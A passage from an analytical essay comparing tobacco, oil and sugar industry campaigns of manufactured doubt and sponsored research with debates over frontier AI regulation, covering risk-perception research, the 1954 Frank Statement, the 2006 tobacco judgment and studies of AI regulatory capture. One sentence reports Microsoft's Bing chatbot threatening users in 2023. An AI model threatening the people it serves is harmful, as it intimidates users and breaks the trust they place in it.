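# How industries have shaped public perception of risk, and which warning signs apply to frontier AI

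## How people judge a hazard, and how producers have tried to influence the judgement

Makers of cigarettes, leaded petrol, asbestos, sugar and fossil fuels have all tried to influence what the public believes about the dangers of their products, and historians, doctors and lawyers have since worked out much of how they did it. The best-known campaign dates from the early 1950s, after medical researchers had linked smoking to lung cancer. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that the heads of the biggest American cigarette companies and John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, set up a research committee in 1954 to fund science that would keep open the question of whether smoking caused cancer.

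Some critics now suspect the companies behind frontier AI of similar conduct. The term covers the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the few companies that build them. A single general-purpose model can write software, draft a contract and work on a mathematical proof, whereas older programs did one job each. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the strongest models that the public can use. Meta and several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, build rivals. The harms that people attribute to these models range from bad medical advice and lost jobs to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Existential risk makes any comparison with tobacco awkward, because cigarette makers faced counts of people who had already died, and an AI catastrophe of this kind has not happened.

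### Hazard, risk and what people make of them

A hazard is something that can cause harm. A risk is how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Bleach is the same hazard in a locked cupboard as on the kitchen floor, but the risk to a toddler is much higher when it is on the floor. Risk perception is what people believe and feel about a risk, as distinct from its measured size.

Early psychologists assumed that people judge risk roughly as an engineer would. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* reports that they asked people how serious an illness seemed and how likely they thought they were to get it, and that most of these psychologists treated fear separately.

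The physicist Chauncey Starr instead looked at which risks people had put up with. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), he compared American records of accidental deaths with estimates of what each activity was worth in dollars. He assumed that a society found acceptable the level of danger it had settled into over the years. On that assumption, the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than risks imposed by others. In Starr's words, people are "loath to let others do unto us what we happily do to ourselves" (quoted in Whipple 2012, *Chauncey Starr*). Starr also thought that the acceptable risk rose with about the third power of the benefit, so that doubling the benefit would make people tolerate about eight times the danger.

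Starr's widely cited thousandfold figure doesn't hold up, although the direction of his finding does. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, reanalysed his data and found that risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities, where Starr had found a power of three. For involuntary activities they got a power of about six, from a line fitted to only three points: driving, commercial flying and electric power. The two lines cross, so there is no single ratio between the voluntary and involuntary risks people accept. Starr's inputs were also uncertain. He valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per American, but Otway and Cohen showed that an equally reasonable method gave about $100. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure matter a lot to whether people accept a risk.

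They also objected that accident records measure the actual danger, while people accept or refuse a risk according to the danger they perceive, often on poor information. A product that the public tolerated while its maker hid the harm would therefore have appeared in Starr's figures as a risk that society had approved. Starr partly recognized this problem, warning that the "influence of authorities or dogma" could disturb the pattern for involuntary risks. He also had experience on the producers' side, having been president of a division of North American Aviation that developed nuclear reactors before he wrote the paper. In 1973 he became the founding president of a research institute funded by the electric utilities.

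### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a 1978 survey, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and their colleagues asked members of the Oregon League of Women Voters and their husbands to rate thirty activities and technologies, from swimming to nuclear power. Each person judged either the overall risk or the overall benefit, then scored every item on nine seven-point scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether it is new, and whether it kills one person at a time or many at once. Scores on some of the scales rose and fell together, so the researchers could reduce the nine scales to two underlying factors.

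*Perception of risk* (Slovic, 1987), the account that later researchers cite most, describes how dread and unfamiliarity shape people's judgement of a hazard. Dread is high when people feel they have no control, when an accident could be catastrophic or fatal, when the thought of it frightens them at gut level, and when some people carry the risk while others get the benefit. Unfamiliarity, which Slovic called unknown risk, is high when people cannot observe the harm, when it is new or takes years to appear, and when neither scientists nor those exposed understand it well. Slovic wanted regulators to use this knowledge to communicate better, but it is just as useful to producers trying to sell a product.

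Fox-Glassman and Weber repeated the survey online in 2013 with 75 Americans (*What makes risk acceptable?*, 2016). People's ranking of the thirty risks had changed little in 35 years (a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would mean an identical ranking), and dread and unfamiliarity still explained it. Dread now counted for more, and whether people choose a risk and can control it had become a larger part of dread.

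| Mean rating in 2013 | Smoking | Motor vehicles | Nuclear power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary (1) to involuntary (7) | 1.7 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Uncontrollable (1) to controllable (7) | 5.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| New (1) to old (7) | 5.8 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Kills one at a time (1) to many at once (7) | 2.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| Calm (1) to dread (7) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| Certain not to be fatal (1) to certain to be fatal (7) | 5.1 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
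| Overall perceived risk (least risky item = 10) | 56 | 50 | 64 |

Cars kill and injure far more people every year than nuclear power does, but respondents still rated nuclear power well above cars. They thought smoking was nearly as likely to be fatal as a nuclear mishap, but they dreaded smoking about half as much.

Fox-Glassman and Weber got less convincing results on which risks people will accept. In 1978, the riskier people thought an activity was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, but that link was absent in 2013. On average, respondents wanted almost no change in the risk from handguns, which they rated the riskiest item, while those who had judged risks wanted skiing to be twelve times safer. Because these results are odd and come from so few people, the survey is better evidence of how people rank hazards than of which ones they will accept.

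Usefulness may also affect how people judge a hazard. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024), which used similar rating scales to compare public and academic experts' views of AI, reports that earlier work on other technologies consistently found that people tend to think a technology is safer the more useful they think it is. Fox-Glassman and Weber found no such link across their thirty items, nor did the 1978 team. But in both surveys one group judged the risks and another the benefits, so neither survey could show whether a person who likes a technology also fears it less. If seeing a technology as useful does make people fear it less, a company can make its product seem safer by advertising its benefits, without mentioning danger.

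AI was not among the thirty items. It would probably score high on unfamiliarity, since it is new, some of its effects may take years to show, and scientists disagree about the worst of them. Human extinction would score near the top of the dread scale. But people choose to use chatbots for their own purposes and usually come to no harm. A company could emphasize this everyday use to reassure people, or the unfamiliar and extreme risks to alarm them.

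### What a producer gains

Most of the qualities in Slovic's account do not depend on how many people a product kills. A producer can therefore lower the perceived risk without reducing the real risk, by persuading people that they chose the hazard, that they have lived with it for years, that nobody has proved the harm, or that somebody else is to blame.

Nicotine shows how much can depend on whether a risk is seen as a choice. Through the 1980s the tobacco companies denied that it was addictive. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction*, a study of internal documents from the cigarette maker Philip Morris, quotes a memo from the industry's lobby group, the Tobacco Institute, that explains why this mattered. According to the memo, the claim of addiction was "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have", because the companies "can't defend smoking as 'free choice' if the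 person was 'addicted'". A jury that accepts that the smoker could not stop will no longer see the risk as voluntary, and will blame the seller instead of the smoker.

Philip Morris held out against admitting that smoking was addictive until the lawsuits began to go badly. In October 1997 it conceded to a US Senate committee that smoking is addictive "under some definitions", and the next year it and three other companies signed a settlement with 46 states worth $206 billion over 25 years. Yet in Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey, sixteen years after the concession, respondents still placed smoking among the five most voluntary of the thirty risks, tied with swimming. The industry's long insistence on free choice may have contributed to this, as may the fact that people do choose their first cigarette. The survey offers no way to tell these explanations apart.

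### A catalogue of tactics

Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021), in *The Science for Profit Model*, drew up the fullest list so far of what companies do to influence science and its use in policy. They reviewed 68 works, mostly academic studies, and found enough evidence on eight industries: alcohol, chemicals and manufacturing, mining and other extraction, food and drink, fossil fuels, gambling, pharmaceuticals and medical technology, and tobacco. They sorted what these industries did into five broad strategies, which break down into 19 narrower ones and then into 64 fine-grained ones. The five are:

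- Companies influence which studies scientists carry out and publish, so that the body of evidence tilts their way.
- Companies influence how people interpret the evidence, for instance by attacking unwelcome studies or the scientists behind them.
- Companies influence how far a finding travels, by spreading the welcome ones through friendly voices and keeping the others out of sight.
- Companies reshape the rules by which governments use evidence. British American Tobacco, for example, promoted reforms in the European Union that required officials to assess what a new rule would cost business, because it expected them to make public health measures harder to pass.
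- Companies build trust in themselves as a source of science, either by advertising their links with universities or, where their name would do damage, by hiding them.

A company can use whichever half of the fifth strategy suits the occasion, even though the two halves seem to contradict each other. When Philip Morris decided which research to fund, one of its criteria was whether a project would make the company more credible.

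Legg and colleagues began with six categories from an earlier review of five industries, coded the works line by line, and added a category whenever a tactic did not fit. They searched for more literature where the list looked thin and aimed to stop when new works added nothing. This method suits building a catalogue, but it cannot show what share of firms use a tactic or how often, because they collected studies of companies that interfere with science rather than sampling companies in general. Their tally by industry is also inconsistent. In the text, they write that all eight industries used the first four strategies and five used the last, while their table has all eight using the last and only five trying to reshape the rules on evidence.

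The catalogue also leaves out conduct that involves no science, such as blaming drivers for crashes. *Corporate practices and health* describes how the car industry used that argument for decades against rules on vehicle safety, speed limits, seat belts and airbags. The catalogue omits most public pledges that companies offer in place of a law, too.

### Where the evidence comes from

Historians learned much of what they know about these campaigns from lawsuits. Each side in an American civil case can demand relevant documents from the other, and in the big product cases this brought out memos, budgets, minutes and unpublished studies that the companies had never meant outsiders to read. Settlements then required the tobacco companies to open their files to the public. The University of California, San Francisco keeps the largest collection, with millions of documents that anyone can search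 online. The Tobacco Institute's remark about free choice became public through files of this kind.

Internal documents released in lawsuits are unusually good evidence, because people tend to be franker in a memo to colleagues than in a press release. But they cover some industries much better than others. Legg and colleagues found that tobacco companies used all 19 of the narrower strategies and the chemical industry 18, compared with 10 for gambling, where lawsuits have released no such documents. They warn that a gap in their table doesn't prove an industry innocent. Some companies also planned for lawsuits. Lawyers advised British American Tobacco not to do research in Canada, Germany or Brazil because they thought courts there would be helpful to people suing it. Researchers have nothing on the scale of the tobacco files for frontier AI companies, so they have to rely far more on what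 the companies publish and what former employees and journalists disclose.

Any such case, old or new, raises three separate questions: what the producer knew, what it did, and whether public belief changed. If a company denied a danger it had no reason to suspect, it was wrong and perhaps careless, but not deceptive. Usually only dated internal papers can establish what it knew. A consultant's memo proposing a campaign doesn't show that the campaign took place, since many proposals are never carried out. Evidence that public belief changed has to come from polls and experiments, because the people who run a campaign have every reason to tell their client that it worked.

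## Casting doubt on evidence of harm

Manufactured doubt is a producer's deliberate effort to make evidence of harm look less settled than the producer has reason to think it is. A case has to meet three conditions:

- The producer has good evidence that its product does harm.
- The producer tells the public that the question is still open.
- The producer does this to delay action by a government, a court or customers who might otherwise stop buying.

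Honest scepticism meets only the second condition. A toxicologist who finds the studies weak and says so in public is doing normal scientific work, and is often right. In plain lying, a company calls its product safe while knowing otherwise, and a single internal report can expose it. But the claim that "there is no proof" is very hard to refute, because scientists can always ask for one more study and a company can nearly always find a qualified person who disagrees. The claim may even be true. Only the company's knowledge and motive separate it from ordinary scientific caution, and outsiders often learn about those decades later, if at all.

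### The cigarette makers' campaign

In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper on the association between smoking and lung cancer, and other researchers confirmed it in a leading American medical journal in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By the end of 1953 the industry feared for its survival. The chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York. PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December, the date on Hill & Knowlton's memo about it. Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* gives 14 December and credits Paul Hahn, president of the American Tobacco Company, with organizing it.

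According to the first memo, the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature". In a second memo, dated 24 December, Hill & Knowlton called the link to cancer "a serious problem of public relations" and regretted that nobody could "stop people from being interested in their health". These remarks don't show that the executives privately believed cigarettes caused cancer, so the case that they had good evidence of harm in 1953 rests mostly on the published science.

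Hill persuaded the companies that they would do better to support science than to shun it. They would pay for research and draw attention to scientists who already doubted the link with cancer. On 4 January 1954 they announced this in a full-page advertisement in 448 newspapers, with an estimated 43 million readers. Fourteen tobacco companies and trade associations sponsored it. In the Tobacco Industry Research Committee's *A Frank Statement To Cigarette Smokers* (1954), they conceded that professional doctors had carried out the recent experiments on mice, but told readers that these were "not regarded as conclusive in the field of cancer research". They then attributed four points to "distinguished authorities", whom they did not name:

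- Lung cancer has many possible causes.
- The experts do not agree on the cause.
- There is no proof that smoking is one of the causes.
- The statistics against cigarettes could apply just as well to many other aspects of modern life.

The cigarette companies' points were each defensible in January 1954. Experiments on mice don't settle what happens in people, and a statistical link can have another explanation. But a smoker deciding whether to quit needs to know how likely it is that cigarettes cause cancer, and the companies instead addressed whether anyone had proved it. By raising the standard of proof, they could keep calling the link unproven for years while the likelihood rose.

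Casting doubt can also backfire. In Slovic's account, people fear a hazard more when scientists don't understand it, so hearing that the experts were baffled might have alarmed smokers. The companies countered this by stressing how familiar tobacco was. They wrote that it had given people "solace, relaxation, and enjoyment" for more than 300 years, and that critics had blamed it for practically every disease before dropping the charges one by one. They also called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business" and promised to fund research under a scientist "of unimpeachable integrity", advised by scientists with no stake in cigarettes. AI companies have no such history, so they may find it harder to use scientific uncertainty to reassure people.

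Hill & Knowlton ran the tobacco industry's research committee, which hired Robert Hockett as associate scientific director in 1954. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* recounts that he had been the first scientific director of a foundation the sugar industry set up in 1943 to fund research supporting its position. He could have passed on the sugar industry's methods, though the hire doesn't prove that he did. PBS noted that after forty years and tens of millions of dollars the committee, by then renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, still could not find any proof that smoking caused any illness.

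### From caution to a product

Cigarette makers' public position barely changed as the evidence grew. According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, the general counsel of Brown & Williamson, Addison Yeaman, was already summarizing the US Surgeon General's forthcoming report on smoking for colleagues in July 1963. The report came out in 1964 and drew enormous press attention to the dangers of smoking. In April 1969, Philip Morris chief executive Joseph Cullman testified to a House of Representatives committee for the makers of virtually all American cigarettes. He said there was "no biological or clinical proof" that smoking caused the diseases in question, according to SourceWatch's *Statement of Joseph F. Cullman, 3rd*. His wording left out statistical studies of smokers, which had produced much of the strongest evidence.

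The campaign's most famous document dates from the same year. In it, someone at Brown & Williamson, or working for it, proposed adding editorial text to cigarette advertisements to counter the industry's critics. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, calling it the "best means of competing with the 'body of fact'" in the public's mind and a way of "establishing a controversy". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* offers only an educated guess at who wrote it.

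This memo was only a proposal, though later writers often treat it as a confession. The author put "body of fact" in quotation marks and wrote that a controversy would give the industry a chance to put across "the real facts about smoking and health", which suggests that the real facts were on the industry's side. The author may have believed that, but still wanted the public to doubt the evidence and planned to produce that doubt through advertising. Together with Cullman's testimony, the memo is good evidence for the second and third conditions. Historians rely on other papers to show what the companies knew. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* (Matthes, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) summarizes those papers as showing that the industry knew smoking was dangerous and nicotine was addictive, and hid both facts.

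### The 2006 judgment

In 1999 the US Justice Department sued the cigarette companies under a civil racketeering law that Congress had written with organized crime in mind. The companies argued that their 1954 pledges were not false when they made them, and that they had kept them since. On 17 August 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler rejected their defence in an opinion of more than 1,600 pages. She found for the government on two counts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order*. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* reports that she saw "overwhelming evidence" that the industry had broken the racketeering laws. An appeals court unanimously upheld the finding in May 2009, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

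When companies are accused of manufacturing doubt, the hardest things to prove are what they knew and why they acted. In this case, a court found against the companies on both points after hearing their best defence. Few other accusations of this kind have been tested this way.

The penalties were much lighter than the findings. The government had once asked for $130 billion over 25 years to help people stop smoking, but later cut the demand to $14.5 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler imposed only minor sanctions and lamented that an earlier appeals ruling had limited the penalties she could impose. She ordered the companies to stop using terms such as "light" and "low tar" and to publish corrective statements. After years of appeals, the corrections ran in newspapers and on television in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung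 Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*. That was more than sixty years after the Frank Statement. The 1998 settlement with the states had already dissolved the research committee, and Kessler barred the companies from recreating it.

### The petroleum industry's 1998 plan

In December 1997, governments meeting in Kyoto agreed on a treaty to cut greenhouse gas emissions. The following April, Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main American lobby group, circulated a draft plan for a campaign against the treaty. A dozen others had helped write the plan, including people from Exxon, Chevron, the electricity company Southern Company and several free-market campaign groups.

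The *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998) argued that industry had made a mistake when it "ceded the science and fought on the economic issues", because arguments about cost made it easy to portray Americans as putting their own lifestyle above everyone else's welfare. It also cited a Charlton Research survey of 1,100 "informed Americans" as a reason to contest the science. When told that some scientists saw too little evidence of long-term climate change caused by humans, 58 percent of respondents said they were more likely to oppose the Kyoto treaty.

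The team wrote that they would achieve victory when average citizens "understand" the uncertainties in climate science, when news coverage reflected "balance", and when supporters of the treaty appeared out of touch with reality. To get there, they planned to:

- Recruit and train five scientists without a long public record on climate, as "new faces" for the media. The media programme would cost $600,000 plus advertising.
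- Set up a non-profit Global Climate Science Data Center, staffed at first by people on loan from companies and trade associations, for $5 million over at least two years. It would offer an alternative to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research.
- Brief members of Congress and state officials, and supply classroom materials to schools, for $300,000. The lessons would "erect a barrier" against similar treaties in future.

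Some of the team may have believed what they proposed to say. Walker wrote, in a text meant for allies and not the public, that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing, and that "most true climate scientists" thought the science did not support the treaty. Exxon is harder to excuse, since its own scientists had forecast the warming years earlier. The plan's details also show that its aim was to persuade. The data centre was to seek out scientists "whose research in this field supports our position", and the team proposed to measure progress by opinion polls, the share of news articles raising questions, and the number of teachers and politicians reached. None of these measures depended on what climate scientists found, though a group that was honestly unsure would have wanted to know whether the uncertainty was shrinking.

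The plan was only a draft, and somebody leaked it the month it was written, according to Climate Files' *1998 American Petroleum Institute Global Climate Science Communications Team Action Plan*.

Walker's claim that industry had ceded the science was not quite right either, because companies had been using arguments about both the science and the costs for years. Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's messages, told the Senate Budget Committee that Exxon had set out in 1988 and 1989 to "emphasize the uncertainty" in climate science, while an internal memo of 1989 also advised more emphasis on "costs/political realities". Coal and electricity companies planned in 1991 to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

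### Calls for evidence-based AI policy

Producers can also attack the standard of proof instead of individual findings. In the 1990s, tobacco companies ran campaigns called "Sound Science" and "Good Epidemiology", in which they demanded unrealistic levels of evidence from studies of harm. Tobacco Tactics' *Influencing Science* describes how the companies designed the campaigns to prevent action on passive smoking. The "Sound Science" slogan was useful because few people would oppose sound science.

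Some AI researchers see a parallel in calls for "evidence-based AI policy". In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have placed safety duties on developers of the largest models. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence of harm" of the catastrophic kind the bill was meant to prevent. Newsom vetoed it, writing that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI, argued that governments should create new rules only once they understood what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, by seventeen authors, most of them academics, argues that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that commit them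 heavily.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and Microsoft never published a report explaining why. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they know more about openly prejudiced statements by language models than about subtler associations. And there is no data on an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine missions before its crew died on the tenth. A government that waits for strong evidence will therefore neglect some dangers more than others, regardless of how serious they are.

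"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" also makes an accusation about motive. It describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries followed on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, in which companies pushed biased science and told the press that there was not yet enough evidence to act. It quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who helped run the company's campaign and later broke with it: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay." The paper also prints three unattributed passages and invites readers to guess which came from the AI debate. That passage is from Lofgren's letter. The others are from a cancer doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco and a 1990 paper by the physicist Fred Singer against action on climate.

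The similarity between the passages proves little, because honest people also ask for more evidence and a reader can't tell from the words what the speaker knew. Green's "always" is too strong for the same reason. It would condemn every regulator who waited for a trial to finish.

Casper and colleagues have better evidence on conflicts of interest. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* had seventeen authors, five of whom did not disclose their ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI or data companies. In October 2024 the authors added a note that several of them had "unlisted affiliations", without saying which. This was a lapse, because a politician would read the article differently knowing who employed its authors. But the article also called for a registry, testing, monitoring and incident reporting, all of which would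 turn up evidence of harm if there were any. A company trying to delay regulation would be unlikely to ask for these. Casper and colleagues fairly criticize the article for giving regulators no particular role in any of this. They also warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one group.

### How thin is the evidence?

One objection is that evidence on the worst AI harms is thin. By 1969, cigarette companies were asking for more proof despite many studies of people who had fallen ill. Nobody has a comparable record for an AI catastrophe. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimating the probability of such an event is not meaningful, because there is no past data to calibrate a prediction. If they are right, a company that calls existential risk unproven is describing the evidence accurately, and the first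 condition is not met unless the company has found evidence of that risk in its own tests and isn't sharing it.

That reply works much less well for harms that are already measurable. Jacob Helberg, a senior adviser at a Stanford centre on geopolitics and technology, said that there "really hasn't been massive evidence" of AI discrimination. Casper and colleagues cite several studies that found language models still expressed subtle biases about groups of people after developers had trained them to avoid hostile statements. Whether that evidence is "massive" is debatable, but it clearly merits discussion. A speaker who dismisses the evidence on discrimination because the risk of extinction is uncertain is treating two very different bodies of research as one.

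For future harms, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which limit how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registering models, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers would supply the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures. They also cite an example from the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, in which scientists predicted damage to the ozone layer before anyone had detected it, and the prediction led people to look for it.

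The remaining disagreement is about how much of a burden process rules impose and whether they lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues call the downside of requiring registration "practically negligible", since some companies would do extra paperwork while the risks of AI affect whole societies. But the burden should be weighed against the part of the risk that registration would remove, not the whole risk. Critics also fear that reporting duties will prepare the ground for heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that if heavier rules follow, it will be because the information persuaded lawmakers, and that a democracy shouldn't protect itself from information about what it consumes. This is a strong answer to anyone whose stated objection is the lack of evidence. It makes little sense for a company to oppose a rule because nobody has shown harm, and also oppose the reporting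 that could show it, unless the company prefers not to know or not to tell.

The date of a statement matters too. A company could have honestly said in 2024 that nobody had seen a given harm, but repeating the claim after its own staff had seen the harm would be manufacturing doubt.

### Independent sceptics

*Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, a 2018 paper by the catastrophic-risk researcher Seth Baum, considers how companies might exploit doubt about superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. Sceptics doubt that anyone will build it, that it would be catastrophic, or that it deserves attention now. Baum judged that most of this scepticism was honest intellectual debate, but he expected large companies to have a strong profit motive to play down the danger and avoid regulation. Drawing on the cases of tobacco, global warming and industrial chemicals, he concluded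 that politicized scepticism would probably succeed, because the subject is inherently uncertain and there are already many sceptics.

So far Baum looks partly right. Investors such as Casado have argued much as he expected, but several heads of AI companies have warned about the dangers of their own products. Hiscott (2025) accepts these warnings as a limit to the comparison with tobacco in *Smokescreen*, a popular version of Casper and colleagues' argument.

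Baum's point that sceptics are plentiful is the more troubling one, and Narayanan and Kapoor are the clearest example of why. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools, and they think drastic policies aimed at superintelligence would do more harm than good. A company fighting regulation could usefully quote them. Yet they have no product to protect, there is no sign that they are hiding evidence, and they want governments to fund research on AI risks and to monitor how AI is used and how it fails. They don't come close to meeting the three conditions, so if they turn out to be wrong, it will be an honest mistake.

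A company can still run a dishonest campaign using scientists' sincere views. In 1953 Hill advised tobacco companies to amplify scientists who already doubted the link with cancer, and some of them surely meant what they said. Those scientists did nothing wrong by voicing their doubts, but a company deceives the public when it promotes only the doubters while its own files contain evidence of harm. A sceptic's sincerity is therefore mostly the wrong test of a company's conduct. An observer would need to know which scientists the company funds or publicizes, which it ignores, and what its own tests have found. Outsiders can discover the first two with some effort, but they usually learn the test results only if the company publishes them or somebody leaks them.

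### What companies argue in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is the widest survey so far of the AI industry's public arguments. It examines regulatory capture, the process by which rules and regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The paper lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and hiring former officials to breaking existing laws, and looks for them in 100 news articles. The researchers chose 75 articles from Reuters coverage around the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act, and 25 from stories that researchers had shared in a private forum. Two people read each article. The study recorded 249 instances in all, with at least one in 89 of the articles.

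They also noted the arguments that people in the articles used to justify such conduct, which appeared in 49 of the 100 articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles), followed by complaints about red tape (15), then appeals to the national interest, such as warnings about falling behind in an "AI race", and appeals to competitiveness (12).

These figures have serious limits, several of which Birhane and colleagues point out themselves. They warn of sampling bias and of relying on Reuters, whose reporting habits may affect what appears. They describe their study as interpretive and do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or what effect it has. The way they gathered articles clearly mattered, since lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the stories that researchers had shared and in 3 percent of the Reuters ones. The coding also took a lot of judgement.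 Before the two readers discussed their differences, they had recorded exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. The order of the leading arguments is therefore only a rough guide, and the difference between 16 articles and 15 is not meaningful.

Birhane and colleagues grouped the arguments under eleven headings. Besides the four most common, these include complaints that rules are inconsistent, that lawmakers misunderstand the technology and that regulation limits people's freedoms, as well as the view that innovation should come before regulation. None of the eleven is a claim that AI is harmless or that the evidence of harm is weak. Most are about what rules would cost, who would pay and who would gain if a rival faced fewer rules. Some of the speakers were government officials who had adopted the industry's arguments, which the researchers counted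 as a separate mechanism.

Denial of harm does appear elsewhere in the study, as part of one of its 27 mechanisms, "undermining risks/harms", which covers disregarding, hiding or minimizing them. But this definition doesn't require that the company knew better, so it would include companies that sincerely believed the risks were small. News reports about regulation are also a poor place to look for manufactured doubt. The cigarette companies spread much of theirs through research grants and advertisements, which a search of Reuters headlines would mostly miss.

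Arguing that a rule costs too much is different from casting doubt on the harm. A car maker can accept that crashes kill people and still think a particular safety standard is too expensive, and others can check its estimate. The same is true of AI companies that warn of red tape, even when they exaggerate. Walker's team understood the difference in 1998, and turned to disputing the science because arguments about cost weren't persuading the public. If AI companies reached the same conclusion, the first sign would probably be a change in whom they fund and quote on the evidence of harm.

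## Paying for studies that favour the sponsor

A company that wants to contest evidence of harm can pay for studies to quote. In 1978 the Roper Organization, a polling firm, told the Tobacco Institute that the long-run answer to worries about passive smoking was to develop and publicize "clear-cut, credible, medical evidence" that it does not harm non-smokers. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes this advice, along with notes from an industry meeting in London ten years later. By then Philip Morris was proposing teams of scientists in key countries, organized by a national coordinator and American lawyers. The scientists would review the literature or do new work to "keep the controversy alive".

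Sponsored studies reach conclusions that suit the sponsor more often than other studies do, a tendency called the funding effect. The effect is measured across many studies, so it doesn't show that any particular sponsored study is wrong. A company can get a favourable body of research even when the scientists report exactly what they found.

### How honest studies can lean

Bero reports no consistent link between industry sponsorship and the quality of a study's methods. Sponsored studies' tendency to favour the sponsor must therefore come largely from decisions that a quality checklist doesn't cover.

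A drug trial only shows whether a drug beats the alternative that the researchers chose, at the dose they chose. A company can make an ordinary drug look good by testing it against a weak rival, or a strong rival at a low dose. *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* covers 192 trials that compared statins, which lower cholesterol, with other drugs. The conclusions favoured the drug being tested in 49 percent of the trials and the comparison drug in 15 percent. Nearly all the trials measured only stand-ins for health, not whether patients lived longer or had fewer heart attacks. Of the 95 trials that disclosed industry funding, only 20 disclosed the sponsor's role.

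Researchers studying harm can make similar choices that cause them to miss a real one, such as giving animals too low a dose, stopping too early or recruiting too few people. A small study will often find no statistically significant difference even when a real difference exists, and a press office can easily report that as "no difference".

*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples from social media. Many experiments on its effects ask people to take a break of a few weeks, but harms such as depression or extremism would probably build up over years and might not fade in that time. Twitter tested whether notes written by users could slow the spread of false posts, but measured sharing only after a note had appeared. The notes reduced sharing from then on, but most of the sharing had already happened.

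They also found that Meta's researchers had used different standards of proof for benefits and harms. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce a difference that large less than 5 percent of the time. In a study of benefits to well-being, Meta's researchers relaxed this to 10 percent. In a study of the 2020 US election, leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6 percent drop in votes for Donald Trump, which chance alone would produce 1.5 percent of the time. The researchers then corrected for the number of outcomes they had tested, which raised the figure to 7.6 percent, and reported the result as not significant. It would have been significant under the 10 percent threshold used in the well-being study. The correction was good practice, because anyone who tests many outcomes will find some differences by luck, but the researchers held the possible harm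 to a stricter standard than the benefit.

Finally, a company can choose what to publish. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several important accounts at once. The bans came during a surge in hate speech around the 2020 protests, and that surge then subsided on other platforms too. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by Facebook on an attempt that failed, so outsiders can't tell whether this was the first thing the company tried or the first that seemed to work.

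### The sugar industry's Project 226

The sugar industry's research foundation, which had employed Robert Hockett before the cigarette makers hired him, sponsored its first project on heart disease in 1965. For Project 226, as it was known, the Harvard nutritionists Robert McGandy, Mark Hegsted and Fredrick Stare reviewed the existing studies. The foundation paid $6,500, or nearly $50,000 in 2016 money, set the review's objective, supplied articles and received drafts. Its research director told Hegsted that the result was "quite what we had in mind". *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), by Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz, reconstructs these events from the foundation's letters.

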